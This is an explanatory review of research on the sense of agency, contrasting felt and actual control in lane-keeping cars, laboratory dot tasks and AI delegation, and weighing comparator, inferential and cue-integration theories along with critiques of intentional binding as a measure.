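# Sense of agency and the illusion of control when working with automation

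## What is the sense of agency, and how does it differ from control?

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Someone who flips a switch and sees the room brighten normally has it. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have studied it because it helps people tell what they have done from what merely happened around them. Engineers have taken an interest more recently, because machines now carry out part of many actions that people used to perform entirely themselves. Researchers distinguish the sense of agency from control itself because, although the two usually match, people sometimes feel in control when they are not, or have control without feeling it.

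A driver is on a motorway with lane-keeping assistance, a system that turns the steering slightly to hold the car between the lane markings. Her hands are on the wheel as the car follows a bend, and she feels that she is steering. Whether the car's path depended on her hands is a matter of fact, and she could be wrong about it. Her feeling of agency is the background sense that the car's movement is her doing, which she can have without thinking about it. Her judgement of agency is the explicit conclusion "I was steering", which she may form only when somebody asks, such as a passenger or an investigator after a crash.

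*The experience of agency* describes the feeling of agency as automatically registering whether one is the agent, and the judgement of agency as a belief about who initiated the movement. That belief draws on the feeling, but also on context, background beliefs and social norms. A driver who has read in the manual that the system steers through bends may therefore judge that the car steered, even though she felt that she did.

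Researchers measure the judgement of agency by self-reported control, the answer a person gives on a rating scale or questionnaire about how much control she had. For the feeling of agency, they mostly use implicit measures, especially intentional binding, a perceived shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its effect. The two kinds of measure do not always change together. *Working with an online artificial partner* (2025) reports that such a partner raised people's implicit sense of agency but lowered their explicit one.

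### Felt control and actual control

A person's actual control over an outcome is how much the outcome would have differed if she had acted or chosen differently. Let Y(a) be the outcome that follows if she does a. If Y(a) is the same for every action open to her, she has no control over Y, and the more Y changes with a, the more control she has.

If the driver had turned the wheel a few degrees less at the start of the bend, the system would have supplied the difference and the car would have held nearly the same line, so she had little control over its position in the lane. If she had instead pulled firmly towards an exit, and the system gives way to a firm pull, the car would have left the motorway, so she had a great deal of control over which road she took. Whether she was in control of the car therefore depends on which outcome is meant and on the range of things she could have done.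 Her experience is a poor guide to how much control she had, because that depends on what would have happened if she had acted differently, which she doesn't experience unless she tests the system.

In a laboratory, experimenters can set how much control a person actually has. Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024), in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, showed people two moving dots, only one of which responded to the mouse, and varied the percentage of that dot's path that the mouse could influence. After four seconds, participants said which dot they controlled. A correct answer lowered the percentage on later trials and a wrong one raised it, until each person was picking the right dot three times out of four. That final percentage measures how much control the person needs to detect it.

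Felt and actual control combine in four ways.

| | The person has control | The person lacks control |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels control** | A driver without assistance turns the wheel and the car turns | A driver feels that she is holding the car in its lane, while the system would have corrected any small error of hers |
| **She does not feel control** | Players at a Ouija board push the pointer and feel that it moves by itself | A patient's hand moves because a surgeon is stimulating the brain, and the patient disowns the movement |

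The scheme comes from the Harvard psychologist Daniel Wegner. *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports his lecture on it. Wegner called the top right cell the illusion of control and the bottom left automatism. The patient in the bottom right cell comes from operations the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield performed in the 1950s. When Penfield stimulated the motor cortex, the patient, awake under local anaesthetic, made smooth movements that looked voluntary but told him, "I didn't do that, you did that."

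Two of Wegner's other examples fit the table less well. For the illusion of control, he described a man in Paris who knew that the lights of the Eiffel Tower came on at six and flipped a wall switch at that moment to impress his guests. The man knew the timetable, so any illusion was on the guests' side. For automatism, Wegner cited alien hand, a condition after brain damage in which a hand may, for instance, unbutton the patient's clothes without any experience of willing it. A Ouija player can stop the pointer by lifting her hands, but an alien-hand patient may have no comparable way to stop the hand. By the counterfactual test, the player has control that she does not feel, while the patient may have no control over a movement that their own brain produces.

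With machines, the sense of agency and actual control differ mostly in degree. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students steered a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, a program discarded any key press that would have turned it away. The experimenters did not mention this help, but warned the students that the dot would sometimes respond late or slip out of their control. The program discarded about 42 percent of the commands on average, and only one student noticed the pattern. When the dot responded 400 or 700 milliseconds after a key press, the students rated their control higher in these trials than in those where the dot responded to every key press. At 100 milliseconds, where people can easily match what they do to what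 they see, the ratings did not differ.

At the longer delays, the help made the students more successful at reaching the square quickly, but it did not give them more control. A student who wanted to move the dot away from the square would have found that it no longer went where they directed it. Nobody had a reason to try this, because all the students wanted to reach the square, which is where the program was moving the dot.

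People can also feel less in control when a machine intervenes. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review by Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), describes a simulator experiment in which the system steered only when the car was straying from the road. Drivers reported less agency than in manual driving, and the reviewers think this was probably because they could easily detect the interventions. According to *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, ANCAP, the car-safety rating body for Australia and New Zealand, regularly hears similar complaints from drivers of real cars that the vehicle is "taking over" the steering, though this feedback is anecdotal. Noticing the help cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2019 review also cites a replication of the dot game in which help raised felt control even among players who knew about it. A lower rating alone also doesn't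 show that drivers underrate the control they still have, since we would need to know how much control they had lost.

### The decision, the action and the outcome

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, distinguishes three levels at which a person can feel agency. Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it ("I chose this option"). It doesn't require movement, since a person can deliberately refrain from acting and feel that this was her own choice. Action-level agency is the experience of starting and controlling a bodily movement ("I controlled how my hand moved"), and outcome-level agency is the experience of causing an effect in the world ("I made the light turn on"). Earlier researchers had already separated agency over the body from agency over the outside world. Wen and colleagues, in their driving review, call these body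 agency and external agency, and consider only external agency relevant to automated driving. Kong adds the decision level, on the view that choosing, revising or withholding an intention is a mental action with its own experience of authorship.

Agency can be high at one level and low at another. A driver following a navigation system feels her hands turning the wheel and sees the car respond, but she may not feel that she chose the route. On black ice, she decides to turn and feels herself turning the wheel, but the car slides straight on. A taxi passenger who names an address chooses the destination and brings about her arrival without steering.

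It is not yet clear how cleanly measurements can separate the levels. Kong's paper is a conceptual analysis that proposes experiments but does not report any. One would compare choices that people make alone with choices they adopt after an AI agent has strongly suggested them. Kong predicts that the suggestion will lower felt agency over the decision but leave outcome-based measures unchanged. Existing results on constrained choice give some reason to doubt this. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes experiments in which people who acted under coercive instructions had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely, and in which the sense of agency fell step by step as the number of alternatives shrank to one. Kong also notes that coercion weakens intentional binding, a measure tied to the outcome, even when people carry out the action normally. Pressure on the decision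 therefore seems to affect the experience of the outcome too. A suggestion is milder than an order, so the prediction may still hold.

Kong also cites an experiment in which people reported about as much agency when they believed a thought had triggered a sound as when they believed a movement had. This shows that a sense of agency does not require movement. But the result supports a separate decision level only indirectly, because people could still feel responsible for the sound.

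Felt and actual control can differ at each level. Kong uses "autonomy" both for the subjective experience of having decided and for the capacity to form one's own intentions. A person could keep the experience while losing some of the capacity. Suppose an AI system presents three options and describes one favorably. The user picks that one and feels that the choice was her own. If a different description would have led her to pick another option, the system had some control over her decision.

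### Levels of automation, and delegation

The level of automation is how many steps of a task the machine performs. The steps are detecting that something needs doing, deciding what to do, carrying it out and confirming the result. For cars, the engineering body SAE International has a scale from 0 to 5, which Wen and colleagues reproduce. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver does everything else. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving, but the driver must step in when asked. At Level 4 it can handle the situation even if the driver doesn't respond. A Level 5 car can drive itself wherever a human could. Level 0 includes cars with warning or intervention systems, so a car that corrects the steering only near the lane edge can still count as having no automation.

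A person can keep a good deal of actual control even when a system is highly automated. The driver of a Level 3 car may do none of the driving and still be able to overrule the car at any moment, which gives her a good deal of control over where it goes. Conversely, someone may perform a step without controlling the outcome, for example by pressing the button to confirm a procedure that would have run anyway.

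Delegation means giving an instruction or a goal to a system that then chooses and carries out the steps. When a person asks an AI agent to book a week in Lisbon within a budget, she has decided on the trip, and the agent picks the flights and the hotel. She controls the destination, because she would have gone to Oslo if she had asked for Oslo. She may have almost no control over the hotel, if most ways of wording the request would have led to the same booking.

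The goal itself may not be entirely hers either. Kong argues that generative AI differs from books, experts and search engines because it responds in dialogue, adapts to what the user has already said and refines its suggestions as she deliberates. If she discusses the holiday with the system before asking it to book, the choice of Lisbon may come partly from that conversation.

### Agency in the moment and lasting beliefs about it

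Besides a sense of agency over single events, such as a bend in the road or one booking, people have general beliefs about whether they control what they do. To measure these beliefs, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, wrote 36 statements, none about a particular action, kept 13, and asked respondents to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers expected a single dimension, but the answers of 236 students in Haifa showed two, positive agency ("I am in full control of what I do") and negative agency ("My actions just happen without my intention"). The two correlated at only −0.39, and at −0.38 in a second sample of 408 adults, so a low score on one doesn't always mean a high score on the other. "I am the author of my actions", perhaps the plainest statement of the idea, loaded on both dimensions, and the researchers left it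 out of the second analysis.

The beliefs are fairly stable. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency. The beliefs also differ from two older, similar-sounding constructs. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can do what one sets out to do, and locus of control is the belief that outcomes depend on oneself or on outside forces. Both overlap only partly with the scale. For example, the belief that outside forces decide outcomes correlated at −0.35 with positive agency and 0.33 with negative agency. A person can also believe that she fails at most things and still see those failures as her own doing. The original scale was in Hebrew, and *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* and *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale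 (SoAS-TR)* are among the later adaptations.

A person's lasting belief about their agency seems to be only weakly related to their sense of agency in the moment. Veillette and colleagues gave the scale to the people who had searched for their own dot, 195 adults across the United States. Those who needed more control before they could detect it scored higher on negative agency, but the correlation was 0.19, less than 4 percent of the variation between people. Metacognition, measured here as how well people's confidence tracked whether they had picked the right dot, statistically accounted for most of this link. Positive agency had no clear relation to any of the task measures, though its items were less reliable in this sample. The analysis of metacognition was unplanned, and the data cannot show whether momentary experiences shape the lasting belief or the reverse. These results suggest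 that a driver's general belief that she controls her actions is weak evidence of whether she would notice the car steering in a given bend.

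## How does the mind arrive at the feeling of having done something?

Whether a driver notices the car steering in a bend depends on how her brain separates her own actions from the car's. Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for the feeling of having done something. One is that it comes from the signals that move her arms. The other is that she infers it from what she was thinking and what happened next, much as she would infer the cause of any other event. Later work combines the two explanations and adds other sources of information.

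### The comparator model

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Moore describes its steps in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (2016). When the driver wants to turn the wheel to the left, her brain represents the position she wants her arms to reach and computes a motor command, the signal that makes the muscles contract. It sends the command to the muscles and a copy of it, the efference copy, to an internal model of the body, which uses the copy to predict where her arms will be and what she will feel and see. A moment later, her brain compares this prediction with the actual feedback from her senses. The difference is the prediction error. If the error is near zero, she feels that she made the movement, and if it is large, she feels that something else did.

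The brain bases this prediction on the command it sent, which may differ from what the person wanted. If someone hits the wrong key and sees the wrong letter appear, the feedback matches the prediction, so according to the model she should feel that she typed it. The brain also compares the predicted position with the desired one, which lets it correct a bad command before the movement goes wrong.

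According to the model, people cannot tickle themselves because the brain predicts the touch and weakens the sensation. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes an experiment in which people moved one hand and robotic arms passed the movement on to the other palm. The touch felt more intense the more it differed from the movement in timing or direction. Large mismatches can also change whom people credit with an action. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reports that people moving a cursor with a joystick attributed the movement to another agent once the cursor deviated by more than 50 degrees.

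It is harder to explain why a match between predicted and actual sensations should feel like anything. A match produces no error signal, and the absence of a signal seems unlikely to create a positive experience. The prediction also weakens the sensations that tell people what they have brought about, yet a cook can taste her own soufflé and enjoy having made it. One reply is that there is little to explain, because the feeling of agency is faint and people mostly notice when it is missing. The comparator would then work as an alarm for mismatches. Another reply is that the feeling depends on the error shrinking during the action, as when a guitarist's finger misses a string and then finds it. That would explain why people can feel in control of a difficult movement that keeps going slightly wrong. It explains a single key press less well, because there is little time for an error to shrink.

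The model also does not easily explain evidence that later events change how people experience an action. Moore and Haggard (2008), in *Awareness of action*, had people press a key that sometimes produced a tone, and varied how likely the tone was. They measured temporal binding, a broader effect that includes intentional binding. People judge a key press that causes a tone as happening slightly later, closer to the tone, than a press that does nothing. When the tone was likely, this shift appeared even on trials where no tone came, so expecting the tone was enough. When the tone was unlikely, the shift appeared only on trials where the tone came.

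When a tone was unlikely, its occurrence must have altered the experience of the press after the fact, because the tone came after the press. A comparator would have had no firm prediction to match against the tone. Moore and Haggard concluded that the experience of action combines prediction with later inference. Their result applies to agency only to the extent that binding measures agency, which is disputed. Some researchers explain binding as a Bayesian inference that two events share a cause.

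### Inferring agency from one's own thoughts

*Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) explains the feeling of having willed an action entirely as an inference. In this theory, unconscious processes produce both the action and the conscious thought of it. The person is aware only of the thought and the action, and she feels that she willed the action when she infers that the thought caused it. Wegner and Wheatley give the example of someone who looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and then sees it move. If this kept happening, she would begin to feel that she was moving the branch.

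Wegner and Wheatley name three conditions for feeling that one's thought caused an action. The thought must come shortly before the action (priority), fit the action (consistency) and be the only apparent cause (exclusivity). A woman who thinks of a tree branch moving would not feel that she had moved it if it moved before she thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if she saw a lumberjack shaking it.

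People can attribute their own actions to something else when another cause seems plausible. In an experiment that Wegner and Wheatley describe, students rested their fingers on a "yes" and a "no" key, and an accomplice of the experimenters placed fingers on top of theirs. The students were asked to sense the accomplice's tiny muscle movements and press the keys to answer questions on the accomplice's behalf. The accomplice could not hear the questions and made no relevant movements. The students still answered 87 percent of the easy questions correctly, and they credited the accomplice with 37 percent of the influence on the answers.

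Wegner and Wheatley's own experiment, "I Spy", tested for the opposite error, claiming an action that someone else performed. Each of 51 students sat across from a confederate, and both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty small toys, stopping about every thirty seconds, when the student heard music through headphones. The student also heard words, such as "swan". On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to move the cursor to a particular toy and stop it there. The student heard that toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. After each stop, the student marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

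The students rated the forced stops at 52 on average, close to the 56 they gave to stops that the confederate left to them. They rated forced stops higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, describes a rise from about 45 to about 60, but objects that this does not amount to students feeling that they had made the stop themselves. A student who couldn't tell who had stopped the cursor would also be expected to mark near the middle of the line. The data were limited because the confederate could not always force the stop. Each timing had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four.

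It is also uncertain that the students did nothing. Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, argues that two people moving one board constantly respond to each other's pushes, so a student may have helped to bring the cursor to the swan. Wegner and Wheatley had checked whether hearing a toy's name was enough to make students move the cursor towards it. When the student was free to stop anywhere, the cursor ended up on average 7.60 centimetres from a toy whose name she had just heard, compared with 7.83 centimetres when the word named something absent from the picture, a difference well within chance. But this check does not cover the forced stops. A student who felt the board heading for the swan may have pushed along, especially since students often said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the toys they heard named. Reimer adds that they may have thought the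 question was about how much their hand had contributed, which has little to do with whether a thought caused the movement.

Nahmias doubts that the three conditions are either necessary or sufficient. A practised pianist doesn't form a thought before each note, yet she still feels that she is playing. He also cites a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost proprioception, the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving, and learned to move around by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and she could see no other cause, yet she described herself as disembodied. Nahmias still accepts that the conditions contribute to the feeling of agency.

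Wegner and Wheatley concluded that the experience of conscious will is an illusion, but their experiment shows at most that people can misjudge whether they intended something. They also accept that the experience can be an inconclusive sign that a thought is causing an action.

### Vicarious agency

People can feel a little control even over arms they know belong to someone else. In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) stood students in front of a mirror with a helper hidden behind them. The helper's arms reached forward where the student's own would normally appear, and followed recorded instructions such as waving or giving the OK sign. Students who heard the instructions rated their control over the arms, and their sense of willing them to move, at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for students who heard nothing. Wegner and colleagues call this feeling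 of controlling another person's movements vicarious agency.

Two further experiments tested what produced this feeling. In the second experiment, instructions that did not match the movements left ratings at 1.77, about the same as silence (1.74), while matching ones raised them to 2.46. In the third, instructions that came three seconds late had no effect either, which fits the priority condition. Students who made small copies of the movements with their own hidden hands gave the highest ratings, 2.87. Copying may not be essential, since students who tapped their legs instead still gave 2.32, but the difference between them and the students without a preview narrowly missed statistical significance. Students in the third experiment who simply heard the instructions at the same moment as the helper, as in the first two experiments, averaged only 2.02, against 1.82 for silence.

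Some students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find, so Wegner and colleagues also used a measure that is harder to fake. They snapped a rubber band against the helper's wrist and recorded the students' skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Students whose session had matching instructions reacted more strongly to the snap than the others did. But the strength of the reaction was unrelated to how much control students reported, so it may reflect something other than vicarious agency.

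No group's average rose above 3, well below the midpoint of the scale, so presumably few students believed they were moving the arms. The previews made them somewhat less sure that they had no control. Nahmias suggests that the ratings stayed low because the students had no bodily feedback.

Prior thoughts also affect whether people feel they caused events further from the body. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found that people were more likely to think they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the experimenters had first led them to think ill of that person.

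### Combining the cues

The students at the mirror had an instruction that suggested control and sensations from their own arms that contradicted it. According to the cue integration theory, the brain combines such cues and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, take the rule from research on perception. Suppose two cues give estimates s₁ and s₂ with variances σ₁² and σ₂², where a large variance means an unreliable cue. The combined estimate is

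w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁.

On an illustrative scale, 0 means "certainly not my doing" and 1 means "certainly my doing", though nobody has measured agency cues in such units. A driver's motor cue is 0.2, with a variance of 0.04, because the wheel did not move quite as her command predicted. Her outcome cue is 0.9, with a variance of 0.01, because the car went where she wanted. The inverses of the variances are 25 and 100, so the weights are 25/125 = 0.2 and 100/125 = 0.8. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76, and she feels that she steered. If the variances were swapped, the same cues would combine to 0.34. The advantage of combining the cues is that the estimate has a variance of 1/125 = 0.008, lower than that of either cue alone.

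Moore and Fletcher use Bayes' rule to add prior beliefs, and in a simple case a belief is one more term in the weighted average. Suppose the driver has read in the manual that the system steers through bends, and holds a prior belief of 0.1 with variance 0.02. This belief is weighted by its inverse variance, 50, so the result falls from 0.76 to (25 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 175, or about 0.57.

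The cue integration theory accounts for the two patterns in Moore and Haggard's experiment: a strong prediction shifted the perceived time of the press even without the tone, while a weak one did so only when the tone followed. Moore and Fletcher cite another study in which previews of an outcome had more influence when people did not control the movement themselves and so had weaker motor signals. They also discuss operations in which surgeons stimulated the brains of seven patients. Strong stimulation of one region in the parietal cortex made patients report movements that they had not made. The comparator model cannot easily explain this, because there was no movement whose feedback could match a prediction. Wegner and Wheatley's theory cannot easily explain it either, because there was no action to attribute to a thought. According to the cue integration theory, a strong internal cue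 can be enough when other cues are missing, as visual cues were here because the patients could not see their bodies.

Moore and Fletcher concede that this evidence is indirect. In perception experiments, blurring what people see has made them rely more on touch when estimating an object's size. Moore and Fletcher call for an equivalent test in which researchers vary the reliability of two agency cues separately. Without one, researchers can easily explain any result afterwards by saying that the cue that prevailed must have been more reliable. The rule also assumes that the cues estimate the same thing in the same units. Sight and touch can both estimate the width of a block, but it is less obvious that a motor prediction and a successful outcome estimate a common quantity. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, a 2026 review, nevertheless presents cue integration as the theory that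 unites the comparator model and apparent mental causation.

### Ease of choosing and regular effects

The sense of agency may also depend on how easily a person selected the action, before any feedback arrives. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, describe an experiment in which people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Each arrow was preceded by another, shown too briefly for them to notice, which pointed the same way or the opposite way. People reported more agency when the hidden arrow pointed towards the key they went on to press, although it did not make the effects of the key press more predictable. *Time for Action* reports a similar result with visible arrows.

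These are simple tasks in which participants are told how to respond. In *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017) studied the question with a livelier computer game. They manipulated action selection in three ways, including by varying how ambiguous the stimuli were and how much the possible responses conflicted. Toida cites their work as evidence that ease of selection contributes to judgements of agency independently of monitoring the outcome. If so, people may mistake the ease of a choice for control over its effects, even when a hint they did not notice made the choice easy.

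People can also discover what they control before they know what to predict. Someone trying an unfamiliar joystick can't yet predict its effects, so she has to move it and see what moves with it. Wen and Haggard (2019), in *Prediction error and regularity detection underlie two dissociable mechanisms*, studied this with three moving dots, one of which followed the participant's mouse while the others replayed recorded movements. They disturbed control over the mouse-controlled dot in two ways. Sometimes it moved at a fixed angle to the hand, such as always a little to the left of where the hand was going. At other times, its path mixed the participant's movement with a recording of another movement.

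Wen and Haggard adjusted the two disturbances until they impaired a simple reaching task equally, which suggests that they caused similar prediction errors. Yet the fixed angle interfered much less with finding the right dot than the other disturbance did. A dot that always veers left still turns and stops when the hand does. Wen and Haggard infer that people detect regularities between what they do and what they see, as well as monitoring prediction errors. This inference assumes that reaching performance is a fair measure of those errors.

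Takada, Wen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Perceptual Sensitivity, but not Metacognitive Monitoring, is Dependent on Varying Levels* that people rely on prediction errors when they have a lot of control and on regularities when they have little. In their experiments, people noticed losing control over a dot more readily than gaining it. This fits their suggestion if a loss produces an obvious error while a gain takes time to show up as a pattern, but a single mechanism that is more sensitive to losses would give the same result.

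### When a machine corrects the user

The accounts make different predictions about how much control a person will feel when a machine alters or blocks her command to get a better result.

| Account | Felt control when the machine corrects the user |
|---|---|
| Comparator model | Falls if the result clearly differs from what her command predicted, even when she prefers the result |
| Apparent mental causation | Rises if the result matches what she had in mind; falls if she notices the machine as a rival cause |
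| Cue integration | Falls if she can predict the response precisely; may rise if she cannot and the result is good |
| Ease of selection | Stays the same if the machine steps in after she has chosen; rises if it makes the choice easier |
| Regularity detection | Changes little if the machine alters every command in the same way; falls if it alters only some |

In the dot game that Wen and colleagues ran in 2015, the program discarded only some of the key presses. The comparator model and regularity detection both suggest that felt control should have fallen, but at the longer delays it rose. Wen and colleagues argue, much as cue integration theory would, that at long delays students could not tell which key press caused which movement, so they judged their control by how well they were doing. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, ratings were equal with and without the program's help. This is weak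 evidence that the students were relying on motor predictions, because the help did not reliably shorten the time they needed at that delay and so gave them little extra success to raise their ratings.

Apparent mental causation also fits the result. The students were thinking of the square, the dot went there, and only one student noticed the pattern in the discarded commands. The theory can also explain why drivers in the simulator felt less agency when the system visibly steered for them. An experimenter could distinguish it from cue integration by varying how predictably the dot responds while keeping the students' success and their awareness of the help constant. Only cue integration implies that this would change the effect of the same help.

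Limerick and colleagues infer from Moore and Haggard's results that people will feel more agency with input methods that respond reliably, and they note that speech and gesture systems often misrecognise commands. If cue integration is right, unreliable input should also make people rely more on the outcome when judging whether they caused it. Someone using a poor speech recogniser might then feel in control whenever it did what she wanted.

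## Does intentional binding measure the sense of agency?

In their point about reliable input, Limerick and colleagues assume, as many other researchers do, that a change in the perceived time of a key press shows a change in how much agency someone feels. Ratings of control are open to bias, and people can report times without thinking about control. Critics agree that people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, but doubt that the sense of agency is the reason.

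### Timing events on a clock

The most common method uses a small on-screen clock called the Libet clock, after the physiologist Benjamin Libet. Its hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds, and participants report where it was pointing when something happened. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) used it in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* to compare pressing a key with tapping one's own arm. A microphone on the arm picked up the taps, and each tap or key press caused a beep 250 milliseconds later. The 18 people in the analysis completed four kinds of 40-trial block with each input.

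The table gives their average errors in milliseconds. An error is the reported time minus the actual time, so a negative number means people thought the event happened earlier than it did.

| Block | Event that people timed | Error with the key | Error with the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action without a beep | Action | −4.10 | 3.43 |
| Action followed by a beep | Action | 2.71 | 33.08 |
| Beep without an action | Beep | 16.46 | 14.28 |
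| Action followed by a beep | Beep | −19.64 | −65.54 |

The blocks with only one event serve as baselines. People are slightly wrong even about a lone key press or a lone beep, and subtracting that error leaves the effect of combining the two. For the key, the calculation is:

- action binding = 2.71 − (−4.10) = 6.81 ms
- outcome binding = 16.46 − (−19.64) = 36.10 ms
- total binding = 6.81 + 36.10 ≈ 43 ms

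For the arm tap, the same steps give 29.65 + 79.82 ≈ 109 ms. If people had made the same errors with two events as with one, the key press and the beep would have seemed 271 ms apart, but they seemed only 228 ms apart. For the arm tap, the interval shrank from 261 to 151 ms.

Coyle and colleagues concluded that people feel more agency when they tap their skin than when they press a key. If they are right, people felt more agency without having more control, because taps and key presses produced the same beep after the same delay. Fifteen of the 18 people showed more binding when tapping their arm, but individual scores varied widely. For key presses, the average was 43 ms and the standard deviation was 67 ms. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of people would show no binding, or the opposite, when pressing a key. The method is therefore better at comparing conditions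 across a group than at assessing one person.

Participants must also keep their eyes on the clock, so experimenters cannot use it with tasks that require looking at something else. The two inputs took each person about 70 minutes. *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* found that the speed of the clock hand changes the size of the binding effect, which makes it hard to compare results in milliseconds between laboratories.

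### Estimating the interval

In interval estimation, participants act, an outcome follows, and they estimate how many milliseconds passed in between. Coyle and colleagues used this method in a second experiment, following a procedure that Ebert and Wegner had recommended. They told participants that the interval varied at random between 50 and 950 ms, but it was always 150, 400 or 700 ms. In another version of interval estimation, participants hold down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last.

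This method needs only one judgement per trial and lets people look at what they are doing. It can't show whether the action seemed later or the outcome earlier, and Coyle and colleagues consider it less robust than the clock. An estimate also means little by itself, because people misjudge short intervals even when they do nothing. The experimenter has to compare it with estimates from another condition, such as one where people only hear two tones, and much of the dispute about binding is over which comparison is fair.

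The clock method and interval estimation may not measure the same thing. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Siebertz and Jansen that binding scores from the two methods are uncorrelated.

### Voluntary presses and involuntary twitches

The link between binding and voluntary action goes back to *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine people used the clock to time key presses they made whenever they liked, and finger twitches the experimenters caused with a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex. A tone followed each press or twitch after 250 ms. In a control condition, the experimenters applied the pulse to another part of the brain, where it made a click but caused no movement.

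People judged their voluntary presses to be 15 ms later, and the resulting tones 46 ms earlier, than when each occurred alone, so the two seemed 61 ms closer together. They judged the twitches to be 27 ms earlier and the tones that followed 31 ms later, so these seemed 58 ms further apart. Their judgments of the click and its tone barely changed. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process that binds intentional actions to their effects, and they called it intentional binding.

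The size of intentional binding depends on which condition is subtracted. It was 61 − (−58) = 119 ms relative to the twitch, but about 60 ms relative to the click. Coyle and colleagues had no involuntary condition, so their 43 and 109 ms are amounts of temporal binding, an unknown part of which is due to voluntary action.

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao et al., 2025) combined 75 published studies that used the clock. Action binding was modest and outcome binding was large. Both were larger when the action was more voluntary than the one in the control condition. Outcome binding also depended on the sense through which people perceived the outcome, how pleasant the outcome was and how long it took to arrive. In the arm-tapping experiment, outcome binding made up 80 of the 109 ms, so most of the total came from the component more sensitive to factors other than volition.

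Zhao and colleagues also combined 48 brain-imaging studies and found a network of movement-related areas that responds to volition, which they suggest may produce both action and outcome binding. None of those studies measured binding, so the evidence for this link is indirect. An earlier meta-analysis of 78 studies, which *Influence of arousal on intentional binding* summarises, found that action binding depended more on whether people controlled when the outcome came, and outcome binding more on whether they could predict it.

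### Is it the intention or the predictability?

People can predict when they will press a key but not when a magnetic pulse will make their finger twitch, so Haggard and colleagues' comparison varied predictability as well as intention. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) report in *Intentional Binding* that Kirsch and colleagues controlled for predictability in a 2019 clock experiment and found no difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary movements.

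Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, reached the same result with interval estimation. A sound or a flash followed a voluntary movement, a passive movement or an external signal, all about equally predictable. People gave shorter estimates after both kinds of movement than after the external signal, but their estimates after voluntary movements were no shorter than after passive ones. The study therefore found no intentional binding, if the term means the extra binding that voluntary action brings.

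These results make it harder to interpret the larger binding for voluntary acts in the meta-analysis. If most of the studies compared voluntary acts with less predictable events, averaging their results would not remove the confound. Both null results come from comparisons designed to isolate the effect of intention, although two null results do not prove that there is no effect.

Attention is a further confound in the clock method. The baseline blocks contain one event and the others contain two, so people divide their attention differently. Schwarz and Weller (2022), in *Distracted to a fault*, tested this by adding a brief, irrelevant change in the colour of the clock hand. Perceived times shifted towards the colour change, and when it came before the key press or after the tone, binding reversed. They concluded that attention may account for much of the binding in clock experiments. Comparing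 two voluntary actions, such as tapping an arm and pressing a key, reduces this problem because the number of events is the same, but a tap could still attract attention differently from a press.

### Binding without any action

Other critics argue that binding comes from perceiving a cause and its effect, whoever or whatever the cause is. On this view, people bind their own actions to outcomes because actions are familiar causes. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that people also perceive a mechanical cause as closer in time to its effect.

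Suzuki and colleagues tested intentional binding in virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand replay a press they had recorded earlier, or saw the button go down with no hand on it. A tone followed, and they estimated the interval between the button's movement and the tone. Their estimates were equally short whether they pressed the button or watched the recorded hand, and longer when no hand appeared. But in a follow-up experiment, people reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. If binding tracked the sense of agency, it should also have been stronger when they pressed the button than when they watched the recorded hand.

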